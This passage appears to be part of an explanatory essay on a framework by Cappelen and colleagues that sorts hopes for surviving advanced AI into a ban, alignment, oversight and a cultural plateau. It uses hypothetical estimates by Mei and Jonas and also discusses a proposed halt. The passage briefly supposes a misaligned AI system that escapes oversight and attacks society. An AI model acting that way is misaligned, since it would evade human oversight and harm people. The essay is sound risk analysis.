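Mei puts most of her hope in a ban, and Jonas puts most of his in alignment. Cappelen and colleagues argue that such differences should lead to different plans. Someone like Mei should prepare to use AI accidents to win support for a ban, while someone who relies on alignment should look for conditions under which AI systems would be content to coexist with humans.

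The framework separates a political success from a technical one, which an overall estimate can't do. It also accommodates people who doubt that anyone will build dangerous AI. But the estimate for alignment still combines difficulty with effort. Jonas could reach 60% because he thinks a serious effort is two-thirds likely and would have a 90% chance of working, while anything less would have no chance. He could also think the chance is 60% however hard people try. Persuading developers to do more would help only in the first case.

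The estimates can also depend on one another. If a ban fails because rival countries don't trust each other, the same distrust will probably make them rush, so the chance of alignment after a failed ban may be lower than in general. The method allows for this as long as people consider why the earlier hopes would have failed.

Resilience doesn't fit neatly into any of the four. It is closest to oversight but not quite the same, since a society with better defenses might survive an attack by a misaligned system that it had failed to detect in time.

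Cappelen and colleagues count a cultural plateau as a success only if the ban protects humanity for thousands of years. If the halt proposed by Scher and colleagues lasted a few decades and ended with someone building an aligned superintelligence, it would instead count as a success for alignment, and the halt would be part of the effort that made that success possible. Someone who supports a halt might therefore be counting on people never to build superintelligence, or on researchers to learn how to build it safely before the halt ends.
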